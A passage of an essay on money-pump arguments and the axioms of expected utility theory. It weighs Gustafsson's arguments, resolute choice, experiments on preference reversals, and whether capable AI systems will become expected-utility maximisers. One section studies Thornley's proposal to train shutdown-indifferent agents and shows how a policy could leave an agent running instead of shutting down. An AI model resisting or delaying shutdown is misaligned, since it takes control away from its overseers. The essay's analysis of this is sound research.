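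This is a good answer, but it doesn't apply to every contestant. Some people who make Allais's choices may want to avoid regret or disappointment, and we could include those feelings in the outcomes. But *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) points out that someone could care only about money and still make the same choices. For that person, $1M is the same outcome whichever balls were in the drum.

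The principle also has to allow some histories to matter. *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who pays to move from one city to the next and eventually returns to the first. An observer who sees a money pump here may have misunderstood what this person wants, which could be a journey rather than a location. Gustafsson's principle can allow for this, since wanting to travel is rational. The traveller then has preferences among journeys, and we can ask whether those are cyclic. Mr. S., who spends the afternoon swapping contracts across a desk, presumably doesn't value the series of trades for its own sake.

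One objection to the principle is that it makes identity intransitive. The coffee drinker can tell one lump of sugar from three, but she can't tell either from two. For her, one lump would be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one would not be the same as three. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three, because she can taste the difference between one and three but not between two and three.

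The principle's main drawback is that it makes a substantive claim about what people may want. Expected utility theory is attractive partly because it doesn't judge people's ends and requires only that their preferences be coherent. To apply the axioms, Gustafsson must first decide that fairness is worth caring about and that keeping to a plan for its own sake is not. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. A runner may finish a race partly because she said she would, even though she would otherwise prefer to stop. If her attitude is rational, the plan should count as part of the outcome, and Mr. S. may be able to say the same about his. The pump can't show that he's wrong, because the dean can't construct it until someone has settled which outcomes are the same.

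### Whether lotteries are means or ends

Critics of the argument for Independence disagree about where it fails. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes a stalemate between two of them. Teddy Seidenfeld accepts that agents who violate the axiom will behave as the argument says, but denies that this is irrational, because no better course is available to them. McClennen accepts that the behaviour would be irrational, but denies that they must behave that way.

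*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* traces the disagreement to an unanswered question about the agent's ends. Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, whatever they are. An agent's attitudes to outcomes, such as having $1M, help determine her ends. Her attitudes to lotteries might too, or they might only reflect her views about good ways to get the outcomes she wants.

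Suppose that lotteries are ends for the contestant. Before the draw, she wants L4. After one of balls 1–11 comes up, her prospects are different, and she wants the sure million more than the gamble. Her choices then serve the ends she has at each point, so we can't use the argument to show that they are instrumentally irrational. The paper argues that, on this reading, we can't defend even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty.

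If only outcomes are ends, losing the dollar counts against her, since she has a dollar less whichever ball comes up. But her preference for the million over the gamble is then only a view about means. She can refuse the swap without sacrificing anything she wants for its own sake, so she can rationally keep to her plan and never pay. Satisfying Independence is therefore one good way to avoid the loss, but not the only way.

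Gustafsson could reply that acting against one's overall preference is irrational even when the preference concerns means. But that claim needs its own argument, and the loss of a dollar doesn't provide one.

The dilemma helps Mr. S. much less. His three posts are sure outcomes, so his preferences among them concern his ends on either reading. When he keeps A at node 3, he gives up something he wants more and gets nothing in exchange, since a payment is no longer at stake. He can avoid paying the dean only by being ready to do this. An agent with acyclic preferences over the same posts would never have to choose between paying and acting against its ends. Resolute choice is therefore a more serious threat to the argument for Independence than to the argument against cycles.

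### Choosing a policy once

Under updateless decision theory, an agent works out which policy would have been best before it learned anything, then does what that policy prescribes for its current situation, even if it never adopted the policy earlier. *On Money-Pump Arguments* contends that this way of choosing invalidates Decision-Tree Separability, because an agent can do well in some decision problems only by caring about what happens in branches it is no longer in.

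In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a perfect predictor tosses a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. After heads, your prize depends on what you would have done after tails, so paying now seems only to cost you $100. The same is true after tails. Someone who reasons like this refuses either way and gets nothing, while someone whose policy is to pay either way gains $9,900.

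This is a strong case against the claim that Decision-Tree Separability always holds, at least for agents who consider only what their choices cause. An agent who takes paying after heads as evidence that it would have paid after tails may pay without rejecting separability. But the case depends on a predictor who rewards people for what they would have done in a situation that never arose, and neither the dean nor the host does this. Gustafsson could restrict separability to decision trees without such predictors and still have every tree he needs.

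For the contestant, the updateless policy is the resolute plan of keeping L4 and refusing both offers. It protects her without requiring a promise to herself, but she still has to turn down the million when the host offers it. Updatelessness gives Mr. S. less guidance because, with cyclic preferences, he has no best policy to carry out. *On Money-Pump Arguments* accepts transitivity but expresses doubts about the arguments for Independence and Continuity.

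Separability does not assume that agents have no memories, though some readers of Gustafsson object that it does. Mr. S. may remember every offer he has declined and use those memories to predict what the dean will do next. Separability requires only that his lost options don't themselves affect which of the remaining choices are rational. Memory lets an agent follow a plan, or refuse whatever is worse than something they have turned down, but whether they have reason to do so is a separate question.

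An agent can stick to its plans and still violate the axioms. If Mr. S. has planned to stop at B in the standard pump, he will refuse A− when the dean offers it. If the dean had offered him only those two posts, he would have taken A−. No utility function over the posts fits both choices, since it would have to rank each above the other. The contestant likewise refuses to trade her 10/11 chance of $5M for $1M if she has just avoided drawing one of the other 89 balls, but she would take the $1M if the host began with that offer. Both can go on violating the axioms without paying anyone for what they could have kept.

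## Judging what exploitability shows about an agent

Set resolute choice aside and suppose that the upfront pump works and Mr. S. pays the dean his dollar. The payment alone doesn't support Gustafsson's conclusion that Mr. S.'s preferences are irrational, or the conclusion of some writers on artificial intelligence that capable agents won't have preferences like his. To call the preferences irrational, we need a link between this one payment and the preferences Mr. S. has for the rest of his life. To predict that capable agents will lack them, we need evidence that agents encounter such pumps, that the losses are large enough to matter, and that agents respond by changing their preferences.

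### Two professors and one phone call

If nobody ever makes Mr. S. an offer, he loses no money through his cyclic preferences, and he may fairly ask what is wrong with them. Gustafsson answers with Preferential Invulnerability, the principle that preferences which would force someone to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson doesn't claim that acyclic preferences are useful.

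Cyclic preferences, if they are irrational at all, seem to be irrational even in someone who never faces a pump, just as a smoke alarm with a dead battery is defective even if the house never catches fire. Suppose two professors have the same cyclic preferences, and the dean phones only one of them. If cyclic preferences were irrational only in people who face a pump, the call would have made that professor's preferences irrational but not the other's. That is hard to believe, since until the call the two would have answered every question about the three posts in the same way.

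But we know that a smoke alarm is for detecting fires, so we can judge it by what it would do in one. Burning up on the surface of the sun wouldn't show that a raincoat was defective, and a critic may say that an endless supply of well-informed deans is about as irrelevant to judging preferences. On this view, we should judge preferences by what they would lead to, but only in situations the agent has some chance of meeting.

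The principle is narrower than this objection suggests, because it applies only when an agent's actions violate some other requirement. In Mr. S.'s case, that requirement is the Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids knowingly paying for what one could keep for free. Suppose instead that a billionaire gives a million dollars to everyone with cyclic preferences. People with acyclic preferences miss out, but this doesn't force them to do anything irrational, so the principle doesn't count it against them.

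The principle is therefore only as reliable as the requirements we combine it with. If some possible situation forced everyone to violate one of them, the principle would imply that everyone's preferences are irrational. Critics of money-pump arguments say that an endless series of offers is such a situation.

### Ever larger sums

Nora prefers more money to less. A banker offers her $1, then $2 in place of the $1, then $3 in place of the $2, and so on without end. Each offer could take half as long as the one before, so that the whole series fits into an hour. She can stop at any point by refusing the next offer and keep what she has. But if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay the banker $1.

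Each offer is better than what she holds, so if she judges them one at a time, she accepts them all and loses a dollar, though she could have walked away at the start. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer $2 to $1, so if her preferences force her into this loss, money-pump arguments would wrongly count them as irrational.

Gustafsson replies that Nora's preferences can't force her to accept every offer if she looks ahead. There is no last offer from which ordinary backward induction could start, so he argues by contradiction. Suppose that rationality required Nora to accept every offer. At the first one, she would foresee that accepting leads to losing a dollar, whereas refusing costs nothing. Rationality would then require her to refuse, which contradicts the supposition.

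She might still be permitted, though not required, to accept every offer. To exclude that too, Gustafsson uses a stricter rule, preventative backward induction. The rule forbids an option if that option could lead, through choices that aren't irrational, to a result worse than anything the alternative could lead to. If accepting every offer were permissible, accepting the first could lead to losing a dollar, which is worse than walking away, so the rule would forbid accepting the first.

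The stricter rule is hard to accept for anyone who thought Ms. T. needn't be so cautious about her later choices. Under that rule, Nora shouldn't take the first dollar if she might go on to accept everything, even though stopping at any point after taking it would leave her better off. But Preferential Invulnerability rules out only preferences that force a violation, so the first proof is enough to show that it doesn't rule out Nora's.

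Nora can't adopt a rule of always ending such a series at the first opportunity. If the banker proposed, before the first offer, to go away for 50 cents, the rule would make her pay for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson only sketches an alternative, in which she discards any reason for choosing that she would no longer find convincing later in the series. A plan to stop at $1,000 fails this test, because once she has $1,000 she'll see nothing special about that number and will want one more dollar. Her reason for not paying the 50 cents passes. She therefore refuses to pay, refuses the first dollar, and goes home with what she brought.

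She has then forgone a sure gain, but she would have done so anywhere she stopped, since stopping at $1,000 forgoes $1,001. If forgoing a sure gain were irrational, Preferential Invulnerability would imply that it is irrational to prefer more money to less. This is why Gustafsson treats only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. It is another reason not to count Cantwell's three pairs of posts as a money pump. Mr. S. always ends up with a post he could have had on better terms, but he may not have paid to end up with the one he started with.

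The distinction avoids calling Nora irrational, but Gustafsson's advice serves her badly. Someone who picks an arbitrary number and sticks to it gains $1,000, much more than the dollar Mr. S. saves by sticking to a plan. We could also avoid condemning Nora by saying that forgoing a sure gain is irrational only in a finite series of offers. An agent who satisfies the axioms and reasons backward never does so in a finite series, while in an endless one there may be no best plan for anybody. Cantwell's case would then count against Mr. S. after all. So the infinite pump doesn't show that Gustafsson's narrower test is the only safe one.

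### Whether the loss is the fault or a symptom

Frank Ramsey and, later, the philosopher Brian Skyrms interpreted Dutch books in a way that makes the money hardly matter. A bettor who is willing to pay $1.20 for two tickets that are together worth $1 values the same dollar inconsistently, whether or not anyone sells him the tickets. If money pumps work the same way, we barely need Preferential Invulnerability, because the agent is inconsistent even if he never meets an exploiter.

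In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper (2014) reads the story of Mr. S. as one in which the department head's bribes only put a price on choices that would be irrational anyway. Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity he prefers A to C, but he also prefers C to A. The same reasoning gives him contradictory preferences about each of the other two pairs.

This derivation assumes Transitivity, which the pump was supposed to support. Mr. S. never said that he preferred A to C. That preference follows only if Transitivity already governs his preferences, and without it, his three comparisons are peculiar but don't contradict one another. The bettor's inconsistency is easier to state, because the two tickets together are the same thing as a dollar. Anyone who treats the money pump as a mere illustration therefore needs another argument against cycles. Davidson and colleagues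 gave one before they told the story, arguing that whichever post Mr. S. chooses, he prefers another.

According to Piper, Gustafsson once drew a stronger conclusion from this, arguing in 2013 that the series of trades is unnecessary, since the department head could offer all three posts at once and Mr. S. would have to choose one while preferring another. Piper objects that a single choice can't be cyclic. If Mr. S. picks B from the three, B is his most preferred post, and any ranking he gives of all three at once is transitive. To have preferred something else to B, he must have made an earlier comparison, which means the case still involves a series.

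The objection assumes that preferences exist only in choices. Piper attributes that theory to Davidson and colleagues and says that Gustafsson would need a different account of preference to avoid the objection. Gustafsson's later book gives one, in which a preference is a disposition to rank two things in a certain way when comparing them. On that account, Mr. S. can have all three dispositions at once, just as a glass can be both fragile and soluble in acid before anyone drops or dissolves it. But Piper's point still matters to an observer who can see only choices, since no single choice can reveal a cycle.

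We can't infer that someone has cyclic preferences from seeing them pay to return to the option they started with. Block and Barnett object in *Transitivity and the Money Pump* that the three decisions happen at different times and that tastes may change in between. This objection doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument, which holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout.

In 1986, Schick raised a different difficulty, that an agent need not value trades one at a time. The bettor would pay 60 cents for either ticket alone, but he may notice that the pair is worth $1 and refuse to pay $1.20 for it. Similarly, Mr. S. may want each of the dean's three swaps separately but not all three together, since they would leave him with his own post and a dollar less. People value many things this way. Someone who would pay $3 for a coffee or $3 for a tea need not be willing to pay $6 for both.

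Schick's objection works against any pump that adds up separate trades, including Dougherty's with the three flavours of ice cream. It doesn't help Mr. S. in the upfront pump, where he makes a single payment and no swaps. There he compares whole courses of action, as Schick would want, and still pays because he can't rely on himself to carry out the course that would have cost him nothing.

### From criticism to prediction

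In 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro tried to derive the expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from assumed axioms. A self-improving AI system would presumably remove its vulnerabilities, so it would come to maximise expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed and popularised the argument. In one of his examples, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with their original slice and a penny less.

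The argument's first step is that agents who don't act like expected-utility maximisers are open to exploitation, and its second is that sufficiently advanced agents won't be. Thornley disputes the first step, since agents with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps by following his policy. The second step doesn't follow from anything Gustafsson says, since he asks only what rationality forbids.

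Adam Bales disputes both steps in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which PhilPeople lists as a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*. He points out that companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards presumably keep voting because the cycles rarely lead to losses, or because the advantages of voting outweigh those losses. Bales thinks the same may be true of preferences in an AI system. Satisfying the axioms wouldn't protect it from lies, threats or better-informed traders, and the effort of satisfying them exactly could go into something more useful. He accepts that pressure to be competent may push systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in the situations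 they meet most often.

Yudkowsky's own view allows for something similar, because a system could be immune to every pump humans can devise without being immune to all possible pumps. That is a more plausible prediction, and it may be nearly as useful to people who have to deal with such a system, but it doesn't imply that the system satisfies the axioms.

### Exploiters and losses

To pump Mr. S., the dean has to know how he ranks the posts, control all three of them, and be willing to spend time on the trades. A commenter on the forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* doubts that strict money pumps are much of a practical worry, for AI or otherwise, unless an agent has intransitive preferences built into it from outside. The commenter adds that someone who pays for small benefits an observer can't see may look exactly like the victim of a pump.

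Agents can also lose money without an exploiter. Suppose someone prefers a flat near work to one by the sea, a flat by the sea to one near friends, and a flat near friends to one near work. If they judge each move on its own, they will keep paying removal firms that know nothing about the cycle. Losses like these are likelier than deliberate exploitation. But they happen only to someone who doesn't look ahead, and a capable agent could avoid them by planning better, without changing its preferences.

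How much a cycle costs also depends on how often someone can exploit it. *Money pumping* calls a pump strong if it returns the victim to exactly the same position, so the exploiter can start again at once. The pumps against people who violate Independence are weak, because they end when someone draws a ball, and the set-up may never recur. An agent with such a fault might lose a dollar once in its life, so removing the fault would not be worth two dollars' worth of effort.

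### Why the loser might not reform

If the losses were frequent and large, Mr. S. would have a reason to stop losing money, but it is less clear that he would have a reason to stop having cyclic preferences. In the standard pump, he judges each of the three trades to be an improvement, but he also judges A to be better than A−, which means he has ended up a dollar worse off. The pump shows that these four judgments conflict, but not which of them he should give up.

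He could restore order by dropping any one of his three preferences among the posts, and the results would be quite different.

| Preference he drops | Ranking that remains | Post he would choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C over A | A, B, C | Full professor |
| A over B | B, C, A | Associate professor |
| B over C | C, A, B | Assistant professor |

Each of these reforms also has a drawback by his present preferences. If he drops his preference for C over A and adopts the first ranking, he will later pay to be a full professor rather than an assistant professor, which he would now regard as paying for something worse. Bales makes this point about an AI system that trains a successor with tidier preferences, since the successor would spend resources on things the original system doesn't want.

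Mr. S. has easier ways to stop the payments than changing how he ranks the posts. He could refuse to see the dean, or follow Ahmed's policy of avoiding options that might end badly. Piper reports that Schick's own solution was for Mr. S. to look back over his choices, notice the pattern and discontinue it. Predicting an agent's preferences would require a process that rewards changing them more than it rewards avoiding the dean, and the money-pump arguments don't include one.

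### People who lost real money

Experiments on people give some idea of how agents respond to losses of this kind. Most concern preference reversal, an inconsistency between what people choose and what they say things are worth. Participants see two bets, a long shot with a large prize and a safer bet with a smaller prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite inconsistency is relatively rare.

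Someone who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other is easy to exploit. Suppose a participant chooses the safer bet over the long shot but values the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If she holds the long shot, an experimenter can swap it for the safer bet, buy the safer bet from her for $4, and sell her the long shot for $6. She then holds the long shot again and has lost $2.

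Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through such cycles. As Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe the design in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, participants whose choices and valuations were inconsistent had to make the trades and lost money each time. When they repeated the same tasks, they quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided exploitation in new tasks of the same type, so they had learned more than the right answers to particular questions.

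The experiment partly supports the prediction, because losses did make people's answers more consistent. But the participants had to go through with the trades, so unlike Mr. S., they couldn't avoid losses by walking away. People will learn to give consistent answers if that is the only way to avoid a loss.

Later experiments leave it unclear what people learn from money pumps. According to Loomes and colleagues, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Its main effect was to lower the value people put on the long shot. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples, without taking anyone's money. People who had learned about pumps also tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes outside this type of task. They may have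 discovered what they really preferred, but the result fits at least as well with their having picked up a rule of thumb, such as "don't overprice long shots".

The participants may not have had cyclic preferences. A person may answer questions about prices differently from questions about choices, and have no cycle when choosing between pairs of options. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, looked for cycles among a long shot, a safer bet and an amount of cash. After allowing for errors in people's choices, they concluded from their data that there was no need to abandon transitive models. If human preferences are mostly transitive, we can't learn much from people about how cyclic preferences respond to losses.

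Violations of Independence are easier to find, even among people who trade for a living. List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, gave Allais's problem to students and professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. Both groups showed some of the behaviour Allais described, though a career in trading may reduce it.

### Which mistakes a market corrects

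Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary life from Chu and Chu's results. They think transparent money pumps are rare outside confidence tricks, and that people resist such tricks more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by having consistent preferences. In ordinary markets, people learn from the prices they pay and the purchases they miss.

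Loomes and colleagues specify what people could learn from such a market. Suppose several people bid for a lottery ticket, and the highest bidder gets it but pays the second-highest bid. The ticket is worth $5 to Ann, but she doesn't always bid $5. The table shows what happens when she bids too much or too little.

| Ann's bid | Price set by the market | What happens | What she can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
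| $8 | $6 | She buys and loses $1 | To bid less |
| $8 | $4 | She buys and gains $1 | Nothing |
| $8 | $9 | She doesn't buy | Nothing |
| $3 | $4 | She misses a gain of $1 | To bid more |
| $3 | $2 | She buys and gains $3 | Nothing |
| $3 | $7 | She doesn't buy | Nothing |

Ann makes a mistake in all six cases, but it costs her something in only two. If people correct only costly mistakes, repeated trading should eventually bring the market price close to the good's true value to whoever is on the margin between buying and not buying. Everyone else may go on bidding too much or too little. An observer who looked only at prices could conclude that the traders had become consistent when most of them hadn't.

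People may also change their bids without correcting a mistake. Loomes and colleagues describe a tendency to move towards earlier market prices even when those prices convey no relevant information. In a second-price auction with more than three people, the price is above the typical bid when people are buying and below the typical asking price when they are selling. If people drift towards these prices, buying bids rise and asking prices fall, so the gap between them narrows, as it would if people were becoming more consistent.

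Their own experiment controlled for this drift. With repeated trading, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decay. Nobody in this market took participants round a money-pump cycle, so it is a poor match for the pumps but probably a better match for the environment in which most agents, human or artificial, will learn from their losses.

The results also suggest a limit on what training could do to an AI system. A training process that penalises losses acts on the system's behaviour in the situations that arise during training. It puts pressure on preferences only where they lead to a loss, and even there the system might learn a rule for those situations rather than change its preferences. Inconsistencies that never led to a loss in training could therefore survive a great deal of it.

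### Testing a system that can start afresh

One part of the question is easier to study in language models. An experimenter can pose the same choice to fresh copies of a model that have no memory of earlier runs, which we couldn't do with Ms. T.

As with Ms. T., the test for a gap needs a slightly worse option, A−, but it also has to allow for randomness in the model's answers. Suppose that the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities:

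P(X over Y) = F(u(X) − u(Y))

F rises with the difference in utility, and F(0) = 0.5. If the model chooses A over B half the time, u(A) = u(B). If it chooses A over A− in 95% of runs, it should also choose B over A− in 95% of runs, because the difference is the same. If it chooses B over A− only about half the time, no utility function of this type fits its answers, and a gap is a natural explanation.

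If a study includes only pairs of very different outcomes and forces the model to choose, its results can't distinguish a gap in the model's preferences from indifference. A utility function may fit the answers well because the study left out the questions on which the function would fail. Consistent answers to a questionnaire also don't show that a system would act consistently over a series of trades, where it can remember earlier offers and plan for later ones.

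### Gaps that might be worth keeping

Thornley thinks preferential gaps could be useful in AI systems. He proposes training agents to lack a preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they won't resist when people want to turn them off.

Indifference wouldn't be enough, because any tiny advantage of a late shutdown would turn it into a preference, and the agent might then act to delay shutdown. A preferential gap can persist despite a tiny advantage, but to be useful here it would also have to persist despite large ones, because staying switched on may let an agent achieve much more of whatever it wants.

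If the prediction about capable agents were right, an agent would tend to lose its gaps as it became more capable, which would threaten this proposal. The weakness of the pump against Ms. T. therefore helps the proposal. But Thornley's policy gives an agent no reason to preserve its gaps, so training would have to create and maintain them.

The policy that protects such an agent from money pumps can also work against the purpose of the gap. Consider a version of Chang's pump with shutdown in place of the research post. The agent could shut down now with its task in good order, but it keeps running. Later it can either shut down with the task in slightly worse order or continue. Shutting down then would be worse than the option it has already turned down, so the policy rules that out and the agent keeps running.

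Petersen's limit on how far surprises can narrow an agent's choices is somewhat reassuring. It applies only when the agent's options fall into separate classes. Ms. T.'s options probably don't, but Thornley's proposal is meant to create such classes, one for each time of shutdown. Even then, the limit doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept shutdown at a particular moment after choosing to carry on. It also covers only decision trees without chance events, and real shutdowns involve a good deal of chance.

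## Locating the content: theorem, axioms or premises

The full argument for maximising expected utility has two steps. First, money-pump arguments, if they work, derive the axioms from premises about how an agent treats a series of offers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then derives a utility function from the axioms. Writers who predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility often attribute this result to the theorem, so it matters what each step contributes.

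### What the theorem adds

A few lines of algebra show that an agent who ranks prospects by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. The harder half of the theorem is the converse, which derives a utility function from the axioms and shows that the agent's preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

Take the person with the free Saturday, who finds a walk exactly as good as a 70% chance of a concert and a 30% chance of housework. If the expectation of some function v represents this person's preferences, then:

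v(walk) = 0.7 × v(concert) + 0.3 × v(housework)

Once we choose values for the concert and the housework, the values of the walk and everything else follow. We can choose only the zero and the unit, as with temperature.

This uniqueness holds only if we rank prospects by the expectation of the numbers. We could instead square the four utilities (1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0) and rank prospects by the average square root of the new numbers. The ranking would be the same, and nothing in the person's preferences favours one description over the other. The theorem therefore shows only that expected utility is one accurate way to describe the person's preferences.

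The theorem requires nothing of anyone beyond what the axioms require, but the half that derives a representation from the axioms can still be useful. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using representation theorems to evaluate AI models. It argues that most earlier work only records whether models have particular rationality properties, whereas a representation theorem guarantees that a model satisfying all the axioms has a well-defined objective that rationalises its behaviour. A finite set of tests can only provisionally support the conclusion that a model has such an objective, because the axioms cover every prospect.

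The theorem has assumptions besides the four axioms. Gustafsson notes that its proof needs the standard algebra for combining prospects, which treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery. If someone prefers one draw to two with the same overall chances, the theorem can't represent that preference unless we count the suspense as part of the outcome. The four axioms also don't cover prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes. For prospects with countably infinitely many, Gustafsson adds the condition that replacing every possible outcome with one at least as good, at the same probabilities, never makes a prospect worse.

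### Removing one axiom at a time

We can see what each axiom contributes by treating the difference between two prospects as a transfer of probability. Going from an even chance of Rome or Oslo to a 60% chance of Rome transfers ten percentage points from Oslo to Rome.

On the biconditional version of Independence, a transfer that improves one prospect improves every prospect in which we can make it. Suppose the same transfer turns Y into X and Y′ into X′. Then a coin flip between X and Y′ gives the same chances as a coin flip between X′ and Y. By Independence, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a flip between X and Y′ to a flip between Y and Y′. Since the first flip is the same prospect as a flip between X′ and Y, Independence also implies that the agent has this second preference exactly when it prefers X′ to Y′.

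The other axioms limit which transfers can be improvements. Completeness means that every transfer is an improvement, a worsening or neutral. Transitivity means that two successive improvements are together an improvement. Continuity means that an improvement combined with a small enough amount of any worsening is still an improvement. If all four axioms hold, one number for each outcome is enough to evaluate every transfer.

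Without Completeness, some transfers have no verdict, and we need several utility functions instead of one. Suppose that Ms. T. judges her options from two points of view, and that she now has an administrative post as a third option.

| Post | Utility from one point of view | Utility from the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research (A) | 10 | 5 |
| Research with a dollar less (A−) | 9 | 4 |
| Teaching (B) | 5 | 10 |
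| Administration | 7 | 7 |

She likes one prospect at least as much as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on both scales. She therefore prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them, and between administration and each of A and B. But a coin flip between research and teaching has an expected utility of 7.5 on both scales, so she prefers the flip to administration.

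Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences in this way, given the biconditional version of Independence and a somewhat stronger form of Continuity. Robert Aumann had found in 1962 that a single function can still give every preferred prospect a higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility then need not indicate a preference. For example, if we average Ms. T.'s two scales, teaching gets 7.5 and A− gets 6.5, although she has no preference between them.

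Without Continuity, each outcome needs a list of numbers, which we compare in order, as we compare words in a dictionary. Melvin Hausner worked out this form in 1954. For Vera, the first number is the chance of survival and the second is the expected number of candy bars, which matters only when the chances of survival are equal. With n outcomes, n − 1 numbers are always enough.

Without Independence, the same transfer of probability can improve one lottery and worsen another, as in Allais's problem. Going from L1 to L2 moves eleven percentage points of probability away from $1M, ten to $5M and one to $0. Going from L3 to L4 makes the same transfer. People who choose L1 over L2 and L4 over L3 reject the transfer in the first case and accept it in the second.

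Given a suitable form of Continuity, some function still represents such a person's ranking of all the prospects, but it can have almost any shape. Removing Independence is therefore not enough to give a definite formula like Buchak's risk-weighted utility. We also have to add a replacement axiom, roughly Independence restricted to gambles that rank the possible events in the same order.

A similar warning applies to Transitivity. In the best-known theory without it, due to Peter Fishburn, a function φ(X, Y) of two prospects replaces the utility function. It is positive if the agent prefers X to Y and zero if the agent is indifferent, and it changes sign if we swap X and Y. To compare two lotteries, we draw an outcome from each independently and take the average value of φ.

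Mr. S.'s cycle fits this theory if φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1. If he compares a coin flip between A and C with a coin flip between B and C, the independent draws give four equally likely pairs of outcomes.

| Drawn from the first flip | Drawn from the second flip | φ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 1 |
| A | C | −1 |
| C | B | −1 |
| C | C | 0 |

The average is −0.25, so he prefers the flip between B and C, although he prefers A to B. He therefore violates Independence as well as Transitivity.

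No choice of values for φ lets an agent of Fishburn's kind have cyclic preferences and satisfy Independence. If such an agent satisfies Independence and prefers X to Y, mixing both with a growing share of a third prospect Z shows that φ(X, Z) must be at least φ(Y, Z). If X and Y are also part of a preference cycle, applying this inequality to each step of the cycle gives φ(X, Z) = φ(Y, Z) for every Z. Setting Z = Y then gives φ(X, Y) = φ(Y, Y) = 0, which contradicts the agent's preference for X over Y.

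One can give up Transitivity and keep Independence, though not in Fishburn's theory. For example, moving probability from C to B, from B to A, or from A to C could always be an improvement, even though the three moves together change nothing.

Each removal of an axiom admits agents whom the full set excludes, so the axioms contain the constraints on preference, and the theorem only restates them in terms of utility. But this doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the axioms. Someone who thinks Ms. T.'s preferences are reasonable will see nothing wrong with her having two utility functions.

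### What each pump assumes

The pumps are meant to supply the reason, and Gustafsson lists the premises of each argument. Most of the arguments share the six premises used for Acyclicity: the Principle of Unexploitability, backward induction, Decision-Tree Separability, Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, Preferential Invulnerability and the possibility of the set-up. The table shows the differences, with "Caution" standing for Minimal Unidimensional Precaution and "Eventwise dominance" for the principle behind the three rotating gambles.

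| Condition | Other axioms assumed | Premises added to the six | Premises of the six not used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acyclicity | None | None | None |
| Strong Acyclicity | None | Small charges break ties, or Eventwise dominance | None |
| Completeness | None | Caution; Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | Unidimensional Continuity of Preference |
| Transitivity | Completeness | Small charges break ties, or Eventwise dominance | None |
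| Transitivity of strict preference only | Completeness | Caution; a strict preference survives some small bonus to the worse option; a bonus never makes the better of two tied options worse than the other | None |
| Independence, weak version | None | None | None |
| Independence for Constant Outcomes | None | Dominance between equally likely outcomes | None |
| Independence, strong version | Completeness, Transitivity | Stochastic dominance | None |
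| Independence, biconditional version | Completeness, Transitivity | Stochastic dominance; any souring makes a prospect less preferred | None |
| Continuity | Completeness, Transitivity, strong Independence | Limit Unexploitability; a strict preference survives some small bonus to the worse option | Unexploitability, backward induction, Decision-Tree Separability |

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley relies on a footnote by Gustafsson to claim that the money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all depend on Completeness. He argues that if the pump for Completeness fails, money pumps don't support the other three axioms either.

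He is right about the versions the theorem needs. But Gustafsson specifies in the footnote that he means the strong version of Independence. Acyclicity, Strong Acyclicity, the weak version of Independence and Independence for Constant Outcomes don't require Completeness. An agent with preferential gaps who also has Mr. S.'s cyclic preferences, or who makes Allais's choices, still faces the pumps against those preferences.

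These conditions are much weaker than the axioms. For finitely many prospects, Strong Acyclicity guarantees that some function gives higher numbers to preferred prospects and equal numbers to tied ones. As with Aumann's function, a higher number need not indicate a preference. The function also need not be an expectation, because the weak version of Independence allows a preference to disappear when we mix both prospects with a third.

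The demand for caution appears in two rows of the table but affects others, because every argument that assumes Completeness depends on the premises of the argument for Completeness. Someone who thinks Ms. T. may rely on her own future choices can therefore also resist Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Continuity and the strong version of Independence.

Using another author's pumps may not avoid this. The argument for Independence in *Money pumping* also assumes Completeness, along with Continuity. Combining it with Gustafsson's argument for Continuity would be circular, because that argument assumes Independence.

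Thornley assumes that strict preferences are transitive when he proves that his policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. As the table shows, money pumps don't justify this assumption without Completeness. But with finitely many outcomes, Acyclicity is enough to prove the result for the version of the policy in which the agent picks an outcome at the start and aims for it. Thornley's reply to the pump for Completeness can therefore use Gustafsson's argument for Acyclicity, which survives that reply.

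### Theorems about dominated strategies

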